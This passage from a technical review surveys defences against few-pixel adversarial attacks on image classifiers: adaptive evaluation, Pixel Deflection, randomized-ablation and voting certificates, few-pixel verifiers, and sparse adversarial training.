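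The table lists the known tests of the main defences. Two of them come from a summary by Arvidsson and colleagues. ADnet, a detector for robotic systems, detected attacks with over 90% accuracy on three datasets in which its designers had attacked half the images. OPA2D attacks a suspect image a second time, because an attacked image then tends to return to its original label. Its defence rates were between 93% and 95%.

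| Defence | Pixels altered, or attack | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Selection Denoiser | 1, 3, 5; JSMA | pre-made images |
| Liu and colleagues' reconstruction | 1 to 15 | pre-made images |
| Husnoo and Anwar's image recovery | 1 | pre-made images |
| ADnet | 1, 3, 5 | pre-made images |
| OPA2D | 1 | pre-made images |
| Median filter, or noise at prediction time | 1 | pre-made images |
| Training on augmented or noisy images | 1 | query access |
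| AEPecker | JSMA, CW-L0 | pre-made images, partly known design |
| Inpainting; super-resolution | 1, 10 | query access, apparently |
| Bafna and colleagues' recovery | not fixed | known design |

The first five entries are based on abstracts and later summaries, which don't mention an attack on the complete system, though the full papers may. Arvidsson and colleagues did not test the median filter against such an attack, since they applied it only after the attack. However, they attacked the retrained networks directly, so their tests of training and filtering differed in difficulty.

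Zuo and colleagues partly tested AEPecker against an attacker who knows the defence. They tried, mostly without success, to make attacks with fewer extreme pixel values. This tests one way around AEPecker's repair rule, for an attacker who still tries to change as few pixels as possible.

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. The main lessons from breaking Bafna and colleagues' defence, one of the thirteen, were to attack the whole system, including its preprocessing, and to concentrate on the parts that matter most. The successful attack doesn't contradict that defence's guarantee, which covers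 the rebuilt image but not its label.

### Why blocking gradients doesn't help

A gradient shows how the classifier's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Many defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as applying a threshold or swapping pixels at random. This stops attacks that simply follow the gradient, but the protection rarely lasts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that defeated six such defences completely and one partly.

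The usual few-pixel attacks don't need gradients in the first place. Differential evolution and random search use only the system's outputs. If $D$ is the defence, the attacker has to solve

$$\text{maximise } f_{adv}\bigl(D(x+e)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le N.$$

This is the original problem with $D$ added. Each query returns the class probabilities after the repair, so the search keeps whatever changes survive it, even if the attacker doesn't know what the repair does. Hiding the probabilities makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it, because some attacks need only the final label.

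Results for smoothing suggest how much it can matter whether the attacker targets the complete system, including the defence. On AllConv, the median filter corrected the classification of 57% of the pre-made adversarial images in Arvidsson and colleagues' study. Vargas and colleagues appear to have attacked the complete system, and smoothing cut the one-pixel success rate only from 17.8% to 13.2%. If it had worked as well as in the first study, the rate would have fallen to about 7.7%. The two groups trained their own networks and may have used different filter settings, so attacking the complete system may not explain the whole gap.

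A defence can still hinder the search by removing the differences in score that guide it. Suppose the defence resets any pixel that is more than 20 steps from its expected colour in any channel. If the expected colour is mid-grey, only about 0.4% of all colours are within that limit. Of 400 candidates with random colours, the defence would erase all but one or two, and the erased ones would all get nearly the same score. An attacker who knows the limit can start with all 400 inside it. A defence may therefore not be robust even if a search with only query access fails against it.

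### What would the search favour?

Against a defence with a threshold, the search would favour changes just small enough to pass, much like those in Su and colleagues' subtler five-pixel attack.

Against a defence that compares pixels with their neighbours, an attacker would favour altered pixels placed side by side, because they make each other look normal. Defences against adversarial patches, which are larger altered areas, might help here. *DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model to find and restore such areas, and reports that this holds up under adaptive attacks. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) instead detects the patch and sets its pixels to zero. It relies on patches being highly textured and unlike natural images, which a plain square of nine pixels need not be.

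An attacker could also exploit the repair's mistakes. Suppose a defence replaces a patch once two of its pixels look suspect, and a genuine bright detail already counts as one suspect pixel. An attacker can then alter one other pixel in the patch and make the defence erase the detail. The altered pixel disappears too, but the classifier may still give the wrong label.

### The precedent of Pixel Deflection

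Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, designed a defence for large photographs that combines random pixel replacement with denoising:

1. Make a rough map of where the object is, by averaging the areas that support the classifier's five most likely classes.
2. Pick a pixel at random and replace it with a random pixel from a small window around it. Skip this more often where the map shows the object. The standard setting is 100 replacements, or about 0.1% of the image.
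3. Split the image into wavelets, which are small wave patterns at different positions and scales. Shrink the weight of each one towards zero, removing the faintest, and rebuild the image.

The group tested the defence on ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The attacks had full access to the classifier but were not designed to counter the defence.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | With defence, one run | With defence, majority of ten runs |
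|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 14.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| CW-L2 | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% |

With ten runs, the defence recovered at least 96% of the images on which JSMA had fooled the classifier. JSMA was the only attack in the study that concentrates on a limited set of pixels. Prakash and colleagues left out the one-pixel attack and PGD because they thought neither scaled well to large images.

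Athalye and Carlini then used PGD to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%, changing each value by at most 4 steps out of 255. To get past the random replacement, they used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). BPDA runs the image through the real defence, but when it calculates the gradient, it replaces the step that has no gradient with a similar one that does. For denoising steps, attackers often calculate the gradient as if the step had returned the image unchanged.

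The researchers could also make the classifier give a label of their choice for 97% of images. Because the defence is random, they counted an attack as a success only if it produced that label in nine runs out of ten. Unmodified PGD also reduced accuracy to 0% against a second defence, which used a trained denoiser.

Results from Niu and colleagues fall between these extremes. They also attacked with PGD, but apparently made the images to fool the classifier alone. With changes of up to 4 steps, a ResNet-152 defended by Pixel Deflection kept an accuracy of 19.2%. The stronger attack removed most of the defence's benefit even without being adapted to it.

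### What carries over to few-pixel attacks?

Athalye and Carlini's dense attacks changed values all over the image, so the fall to 0% doesn't predict what would happen with one or five altered pixels. A dense attacker can make small changes to about 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 photograph, and such changes tend to survive denoising. A one-pixel attacker can choose only one position and three colour values. If the repair reliably resets that pixel, knowing the design helps the attacker little. For example, the limit on how far one altered pixel can move a median is the same whatever the attacker knows.

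BPDA may also work less well here. It treats the defence as if it returned the image unchanged. That is reasonable when the defence changes the image only slightly, but badly wrong for the pixel the attacker cares about, which the defence can reset by 150 steps. An attacker who changes only a few pixels would probably do better with a search.

The warning about pre-made images still applies, and the JSMA results help explain why. Random replacement without the wavelet step raised accuracy on pre-made JSMA images to 95.7%. But 100 random replacements would hit any particular altered pixel only about once in 1,000 images, so the defence can't have worked mainly by removing altered pixels. The attacked images were probably so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any disturbance restored the right label. JSMA leaves images close to the boundary because it stops as soon as the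 label changes. An attacker who expects a defence can keep altering the image until such disturbances no longer restore the right label.

### Does a defence at least make attacks more expensive?

Defenders can reply that a defence is useful if it forces the attacker to make smaller changes or alter more pixels. If a threshold limits each change to $\tau$ steps per channel, the attacker needs to alter about $(255/\tau)^2$ pixels to move the image as far in Euclidean distance as turning one black pixel white. That is 7 pixels for a threshold of 100 steps and 163 for a threshold of 20.

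Those numbers probably overstate how much an attacker needs to change the image. Su and colleagues' subtler attack fooled undefended networks on most CIFAR-10 images with only five small changes.

Vargas and colleagues' inpainting defence provides the best measured support for the defenders' reply. A ten-pixel attack on it succeeded far less often than a one-pixel attack on an undefended ResNet, so the extra pixels didn't make up for the defence. With smoothing on AllConv, the same comparison favours the attacker. The inpainting result comes from one group, which used a search that wasn't tailored to the defence, so a better attack might narrow the gap.

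Limiting queries makes attacks even harder. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, the standard search would use 400 on its starting candidates and have enough left for only one and a half generations. Some attacks would still succeed, since Della Torca's small search fooled an undefended network 11.18% of the time with about 50 queries per image. An attacker who knows the design can also avoid the limit by searching on their own copy and submitting only the finished image, although an image that fools the copy may not fool the original.

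Computing time is a weaker barrier. Arvidsson and colleagues' one-pixel attack took about 14 seconds per image on an old graphics card. An autoencoder would take about two minutes to process 40,000 queries at the speed Le measured for one.

A defender can also choose the threshold at random for each image. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100 steps, a change of 19 steps always passes, while a change of 80 steps passes only a quarter of the time. An attacker who can submit the image with the 80-step change ten times still has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once.

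Randomness also makes the search noisier, because the same candidate can get a different score each time. The attacker can average the scores over several queries, but averaging ten would increase a full search from 40,000 queries to 400,000. *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) adds randomness to a patch-based denoiser to strengthen it against an attacker with full knowledge. Taking a majority vote over ten runs, as Prakash and colleagues did, improves accuracy but makes the output more predictable, which removes some of the protection that randomness provides.

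### What should a sound evaluation report?

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But their thirteen cases show that this testing wasn't enough. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues built better attacks using only well-known tools. Their attacks were usually simpler than the originals, but they had to design each one by hand. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a 2021 survey, reaches the same conclusion.

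For few-pixel defences, their advice suggests the following:

- Attack the complete system, repair included, and assume that the attacker knows the thresholds.
- Start with a simple attack and complicate it only if it fails.
- Make the search's score match the attacker's goal. If a detector can reject the image, a candidate that changes the label but sets off the detector has failed.
- Try several kinds of search, including ones that use only probabilities or only labels.
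- If the defence includes adversarial training, train with a strong adaptive attack. Several combined defences turned out weaker than adversarial training alone.

Tests with adjacent altered pixels and with changes just below the threshold would cover the weaknesses specific to this field. If the defence uses randomness, the researcher should run each attacked image through it several times and state how many runs must succeed to count as a success.

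The results also depend on which images are counted. Vargas and Su, like Prakash and colleagues, count only attacks on images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Arvidsson and colleagues use a "normalized defense ratio", which is the share of all 1,000 images labelled correctly after the attack and defence. For the median filter on AllConv, that ratio is 64.6%, although the filter restored the correct label for only 57% of the images on which the attack had succeeded.

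Morshed and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate, the number of queries or running time, the visible change to the image and the shift in the classifier's confidence. They found that few studies report queries or running time. Queries are the better measure because running times depend heavily on hardware and software. For example, according to their review, an attack called CriPI takes about a minute per image, seven times faster than differential evolution. That would put differential evolution at about seven minutes, yet Arvidsson and colleagues' version took 14 seconds.

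Stricter testing standards seem to have had some effect. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Tramèr and colleagues' guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention. It names adversarial training as one of the few methods that have kept any advantage under such tests.

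## Can resistance to a few altered pixels be proved or trained in?

Researchers can prove that a classifier will give a particular image the same label after any change to up to N pixels. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds even against an attacker who knows the classifier's whole design. On CIFAR-10, classifiers built to give certificates have certified a median of 7 to 13 pixels, but their accuracy on unaltered images was between 62% and 78%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary network. Verification programs can certify an ordinary network without changing it, but so far they have mainly done this for small networks on small grey images. Training a network on few-pixel attacks can make it more resistant but does not by itself provide a certificate.

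### Classifying from a random handful of pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed hiding nearly all of the image and classifying what is left. To label one image, the defender takes three steps:

1. Pick $k$ of the image's $d$ pixels at random and blank out the rest.
2. Label the remaining pixels with a network trained on images blanked out in the same way.
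3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the label that wins most often.

An attacker's pixels can affect a vote only if they are among the $k$ visible ones. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the visible pixels, and $\binom{d-N}{k}$ of them avoid all N altered pixels. The chance that a draw includes at least one altered pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-N}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

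A draw that avoids the altered pixels looks exactly the same before and after the attack, so the network gives it the same label. In the worst case, every other draw that had voted for the winning label now votes against it, and the label's share of the vote falls by Δ. If the share was $p$, the label is certain to keep a majority when

$$p-\Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 75 visible pixels, $d$ is 1,024 and $k$ is 75. With one altered pixel, Δ is 1 − 949/1,024, or 7.3%.

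| Altered pixels | Δ | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

If 85% of draws give the label cat, the certificate covers five altered pixels, because at least 53.3% of draws will still give cat. It doesn't cover six, because Δ is then 36.7% and the share for cat could fall to 48.3%. No image can have a certificate for more than nine pixels at this setting, because with ten altered, even a unanimous vote could lose its majority.

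The calculation doesn't use the colours or positions of the altered pixels, so it covers adjacent pixels and changes too small to reach a repair's threshold. It also works on an image that someone has already attacked. If the certificate for the received image covers five altered pixels and the attacker changed at most five, it also covers the clean original, which would therefore have received the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier also makes mistakes on clean images.

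A defender can't try every possible draw, so Levine and Feizi estimated the vote from a sample. They used 1,000 draws to find the leading label and another 10,000 to calculate, with 95% confidence, a lower limit on its share of the vote. Each certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being based on an overestimate of that share. When they repeated the work on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, the median certificates stayed the same.

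The network also has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi gave it each colour value $s$ together with its opposite, $1-s$, so that black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a missing pixel is (0, 0). Filling the missing pixels with the dataset's average colour instead worked almost as well, lowering clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point.

Replacing the hidden pixels with random colours works much worse than blanking them, because the network can't distinguish the random pixels from genuine ones. A method of that kind by Lee and others had a median certificate of 4 pixels on MNIST, compared with 8 for blanking. On ImageNet, it covered a change to one colour channel of one pixel, while blanking covered 16 whole pixels.

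### How many pixels do the certificates cover?

The median certificate in the next table is the largest N for which at least half of all test images are both correctly labelled and certified. The last column gives the most pixels that any certificate could cover at that setting, calculated from the formula for Δ.

| Images | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate | Highest possible |
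|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 93.0% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 76.2% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 11 | 17 |

Showing the network more pixels raises its accuracy but makes each random draw more likely to include an altered one. With 150 visible pixels on CIFAR-10, the median certificate is already the largest possible, so a better network couldn't improve it. With 25 visible pixels, the formula allows certificates of up to 27 altered pixels, but the network's predictions are too uncertain to get near that limit.

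On CIFAR-10, the network receives only 75 pixels, about 7% of the image, yet it labels 74% of single draws correctly. The vote raises accuracy to 78%.

The ImageNet medians depend heavily on ordinary misclassifications. With 500 visible pixels, the classifier is right only slightly more than half the time, so the overall median falls to zero, although the median among images with certificates is 63 pixels. These figures come from 400 images.

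The certificates are lower limits, so real attacks may need many more pixels. Levine and Feizi attacked their complete MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which uses only a model's outputs. The attack needed a median of 31 pixels on 275 images, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the most resistant earlier defence. The proof covers 8 pixels, so a stronger attack could in principle succeed with as few as 9.

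### Getting more from the vote

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, used the runner-up's share as well as the winner's. In the worst case, an attack lowers the winner's share by Δ and raises the runner-up's by Δ. The label is therefore safe when

$$p_1-p_2 > 2\Delta.$$

Suppose cat gets 70% of the vote on a CIFAR-10 image, dog gets 10%, and the rest is split among other classes. With 75 visible pixels, the majority rule covers two altered pixels, because three would give a Δ of 20.4%, above the 20% limit. The second rule covers four, because the 60-point gap between cat and dog allows a Δ of up to 30%.

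Levine and Feizi had also stated a rule of this kind but used the simpler one in their experiments, partly because estimating many shares at once can add error. Jia and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates all the shares together. The table gives the proportion of 500 test images that each approach labelled correctly and certified, with 50 visible pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

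| Altered pixels | CIFAR-10, earlier estimate | CIFAR-10, joint estimate | ImageNet, earlier estimate | ImageNet, joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 69.0% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 60.8% |

The improvement comes from the better estimates. Jia and colleagues also used the fact that the shares can take only certain values to derive a slightly larger certificate, but the difference was negligible in practice. They proved that this certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one for randomized ablation without more information about the network.

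Some applications return several likely labels, and it may be enough for the right one to be among them. Jia and colleagues certified that the correct label would stay in the top three for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images if an attacker altered five pixels.

The same study also tested a common certificate for Euclidean distance, converted into a number of pixels. It guaranteed resistance to one altered pixel for only 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74.6% for ablation.

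### Giving each network its own pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, removed the randomness. They assigned each pixel to only one of many small networks and combined the networks' votes. One altered pixel can therefore change at most one vote.

Suppose 115 networks divide up the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, so that each sees about nine, and 60 vote for cat and 33 for dog. Altering one pixel can change at most one network's vote, and moving a vote from cat to dog narrows the gap by two. After 13 such changes, cat still leads by 47 to 46, so the certificate covers 13 pixels. This certificate holds with certainty, whereas the one from randomized ablation relies on a sample.

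In this simple vote, networks that choose a third class contribute nothing to the certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore added a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes. This raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

| Images | Method | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | separate pixels | 13 | 62.4% |
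| CIFAR-10 | separate pixels | 10 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | randomized ablation, improved by Jia and colleagues | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | separate pixels | 12 | 87.2% |
| MNIST | separate pixels | 10 | 96.1% |
| MNIST | randomized ablation, improved by Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% |

At the same median, using separate pixels gives higher clean accuracy than ablation, by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on MNIST. Raising the median from 10 to 13 on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by 12.6 points.

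Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each network evenly spaced pixels from across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the share of images certified was up to 15.6 percentage points higher than when the pixels were divided at random.

The method also certifies images much faster. One CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 small networks, compared with 5.4 seconds with 100,000 random draws. Training took about ten times as long as for ablation, although the defender can train the small networks in parallel.

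With 180 networks, the method certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 24 altered pixels in any arrangement. Defences built for patches can certify more images when the altered pixels form the shape the defence was designed for. One certified between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending on the rectangle's proportions.

### Checking an ordinary network

Both voting methods replace the classifier. A verifier instead takes an existing network and an image and tries to prove that changing up to N pixels can't alter the label. For one pixel, it needs one check at each position. Each check covers every colour at once by letting the pixel take any value in its range and calculating the range of values that could result in each layer. If the lowest possible score for the true class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no colour at that position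 can change the label. A CIFAR-10 image then needs 1,024 checks instead of about 17 billion trials.

These ranges usually include combinations of values that can't occur together, so a failed check doesn't mean an attack exists. The verifier can then use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slow method that either completes the proof or finds an image that fools the network.

If an attack can change N pixels, the verifier has to cover every set of N positions. A 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, 80 million sets of three and 2.4 trillion sets of five. At a thousand checks a second, covering every set of five would take about 77 years.

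Covering designs reduce the number of checks by testing larger sets of pixels. A covering design is a collection of blocks chosen so that every set of N pixels lies inside at least one block. If the label survives any change to all the pixels in a block, it also survives a change to any N of them. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three contain them all:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

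The savings grow quickly with the block size. A block of 80 pixels contains 24 million sets of five, so in principle about 100,000 blocks could cover all such sets in a 28 by 28 image. Real designs need more because their blocks overlap. Larger blocks are harder to verify because the verifier must allow for changes to every pixel in the block at once. When a block fails, the verifier covers it with smaller blocks and tries again, down to single sets of N pixels if necessary.

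Calzone, which Yuval Shapira and colleagues presented at the programming and software conference SPLASH (2023), works this way. Its successor, CoVerD, described in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), mixes blocks of different sizes and predicts which design will be fastest. It proved robustness in some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes, but only up to three pixels on CIFAR-10.

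A verifier that lets every pixel in a block change considers attacks that are impossible when the attacker can change only N of them. It can avoid this by replacing the network with a linear function that never exceeds the true margin between the correct class and a rival. Each pixel can then lower the function by at most a known amount, and N pixels can lower it by at most the sum of the N largest amounts. If the function starts at 5.0 and the three most damaging pixels can lower it by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, it stays at 2.1 or higher whichever three pixels change.

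That one calculation covers all the sets, but the linear function becomes a poorer match as N grows. The difficulty is that few-pixel changes don't form a convex region. For example, averaging two black images that each have one white pixel, in different places, gives an image with two grey pixels, which a one-pixel attacker can't produce. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted changes, and reports that using it made the best existing verifier between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster.

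*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) combined both ideas. Its verifier first tries to cover many sets with one linear calculation. If that fails, it requires some of the altered pixels to lie in a smaller group, which tightens the calculation. It repeats this step until the proof succeeds or only exact checks remain. It samples a few cases beforehand to decide where to start.

The group tested 13 networks, mostly on 100 images each, and left out images for which an attack was already known. Most runs had a limit of 30 minutes per image.

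| Altered pixels | Images to verify | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% |

For five-pixel changes, FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 images, compared with 375 for an improved version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. Some of FocusBranch's speed comes from processing many checks at once on four powerful graphics processors, which the improved CoVerD can't do.

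An ordinary convolutional network labelled 94 of 100 MNIST images correctly. A known attack could fool it on 27 of those by changing five pixels. FocusBranch proved that no five-pixel change could fool it on the other 67, taking 49 seconds on average.

Larger networks and colour images are still difficult to verify. On CIFAR-10, the group tried only three-pixel changes on ten images and verified four of the images. That network had 4,852 neurons, far fewer than the ResNets in most defence studies. Levine and Feizi could certify a ResNet-50 on ImageNet because their method only counts the network's votes, without analysing its layers.

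### Training on few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training against few-pixel changes searches for the network settings $\theta$ that do best under the worst permitted attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \max_{\|e\|_0\le N} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+e),\,y\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $L$ measures the network's error. Unlike the augmentation and noise described earlier, this teaches the network about changes chosen to fool it.

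The worst attack is hard to find quickly enough for training. Differential evolution takes about 40,000 queries per image, so one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take two billion queries. Zhong and colleagues' *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes a faster attack that follows the network's gradients. It uses separate variables for which pixels to change and what colours to give them. After each step, it keeps only the N highest-ranked positions to stay within the pixel limit.

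The group used this attack in two kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The first, sAT, trains the network directly on the attacked images. The second, sTRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against consistency between the clean and attacked versions:

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x),y\bigr)+\beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+e)\bigr).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and a larger β gives more weight to consistency. The tests allow 20 altered pixels (about 2% of the image), more than twice as many as any ablation certificate can cover with 75 visible pixels.

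Even this attack takes many steps for each training image. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies training with a single-step attack, which takes much less computation but can fail suddenly. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the single-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. With few-pixel attacks, a single step often chooses poor pixel positions, so the network trains on weak examples.

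The paper attributes part of the problem to the error surface, which is much rougher for few-pixel changes than for faint changes across the image. It smooths the surface with a loss like the one in sTRADES and with soft labels. A soft label might assign 90% to "cat" and divide the other 10% among the remaining classes. The paper reports the best results so far for fast training of this kind, again with 20 altered pixels, measured with a combination of few-pixel attacks.

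Training can also make a network easier to verify. Deng and colleagues trained a second version of a 1,000-neuron MNIST network to resist few-pixel attacks, following a method for certified defences.

| 100 MNIST images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 99 | 100 |
| Known attack with up to 5 pixels | 31 | 30 |
| Proved safe at 5 pixels | 47 | 61 |
| Known attack with up to 6 pixels | 40 | 40 |
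| Proved safe at 6 pixels | 13 | 29 |

Retraining hardly changed the number of images on which the known attacks succeeded, but it allowed the verifier to prove many more of the remaining images safe within the time limit. A test based only on attacks would have shown almost no difference between the two networks. On this small sample, retraining did not reduce accuracy.

### Paying for a proof

Pixel removal reduces clean accuracy much less than the voting methods do, but its designers offer no certificate for the label. The table compares the approaches on CIFAR-10, with the AEPecker and inpainting results taken from earlier sections.

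| Approach | Clean accuracy lost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, 75 visible pixels | 14.8 points | label fixed up to the certified N, with 95% confidence |
| Randomized ablation, 150 visible pixels | 7.8 points | same, for at most 4 pixels |
| Separate pixels, median certificate of 10 | about 18 points | label fixed up to the certified N |
| Verification | none | label fixed, for images the verifier can settle |
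| AEPecker, repairing every image | about 4 points | none |
| AEPecker, repairing only flagged images | about 2 points or less | none |
| Inpainting every pixel | 3.6 points | none |

The 18-point figure assumes that an ordinary network would score 93%, as such networks did in two of the other studies. Ablation with 45 visible pixels loses much less accuracy on MNIST, 2.4 points, because a few dozen pixels are usually enough to recognise a digit.

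The break-even formula gives a rough idea of when the voting methods' loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Vargas and colleagues' ten-pixel attack would leave an undefended ResNet about 3.5% accurate. Voting with separate pixels, at a median certificate of 10, guarantees at least 50%. On those figures, the defence raises overall accuracy if attackers have altered more than about 28% of the images, compared with 4% for inpainting. The 28% is a cautious estimate, because accuracy under a real attack would probably be above the guaranteed minimum. The 4% would rise if someone found a better attack on inpainting.
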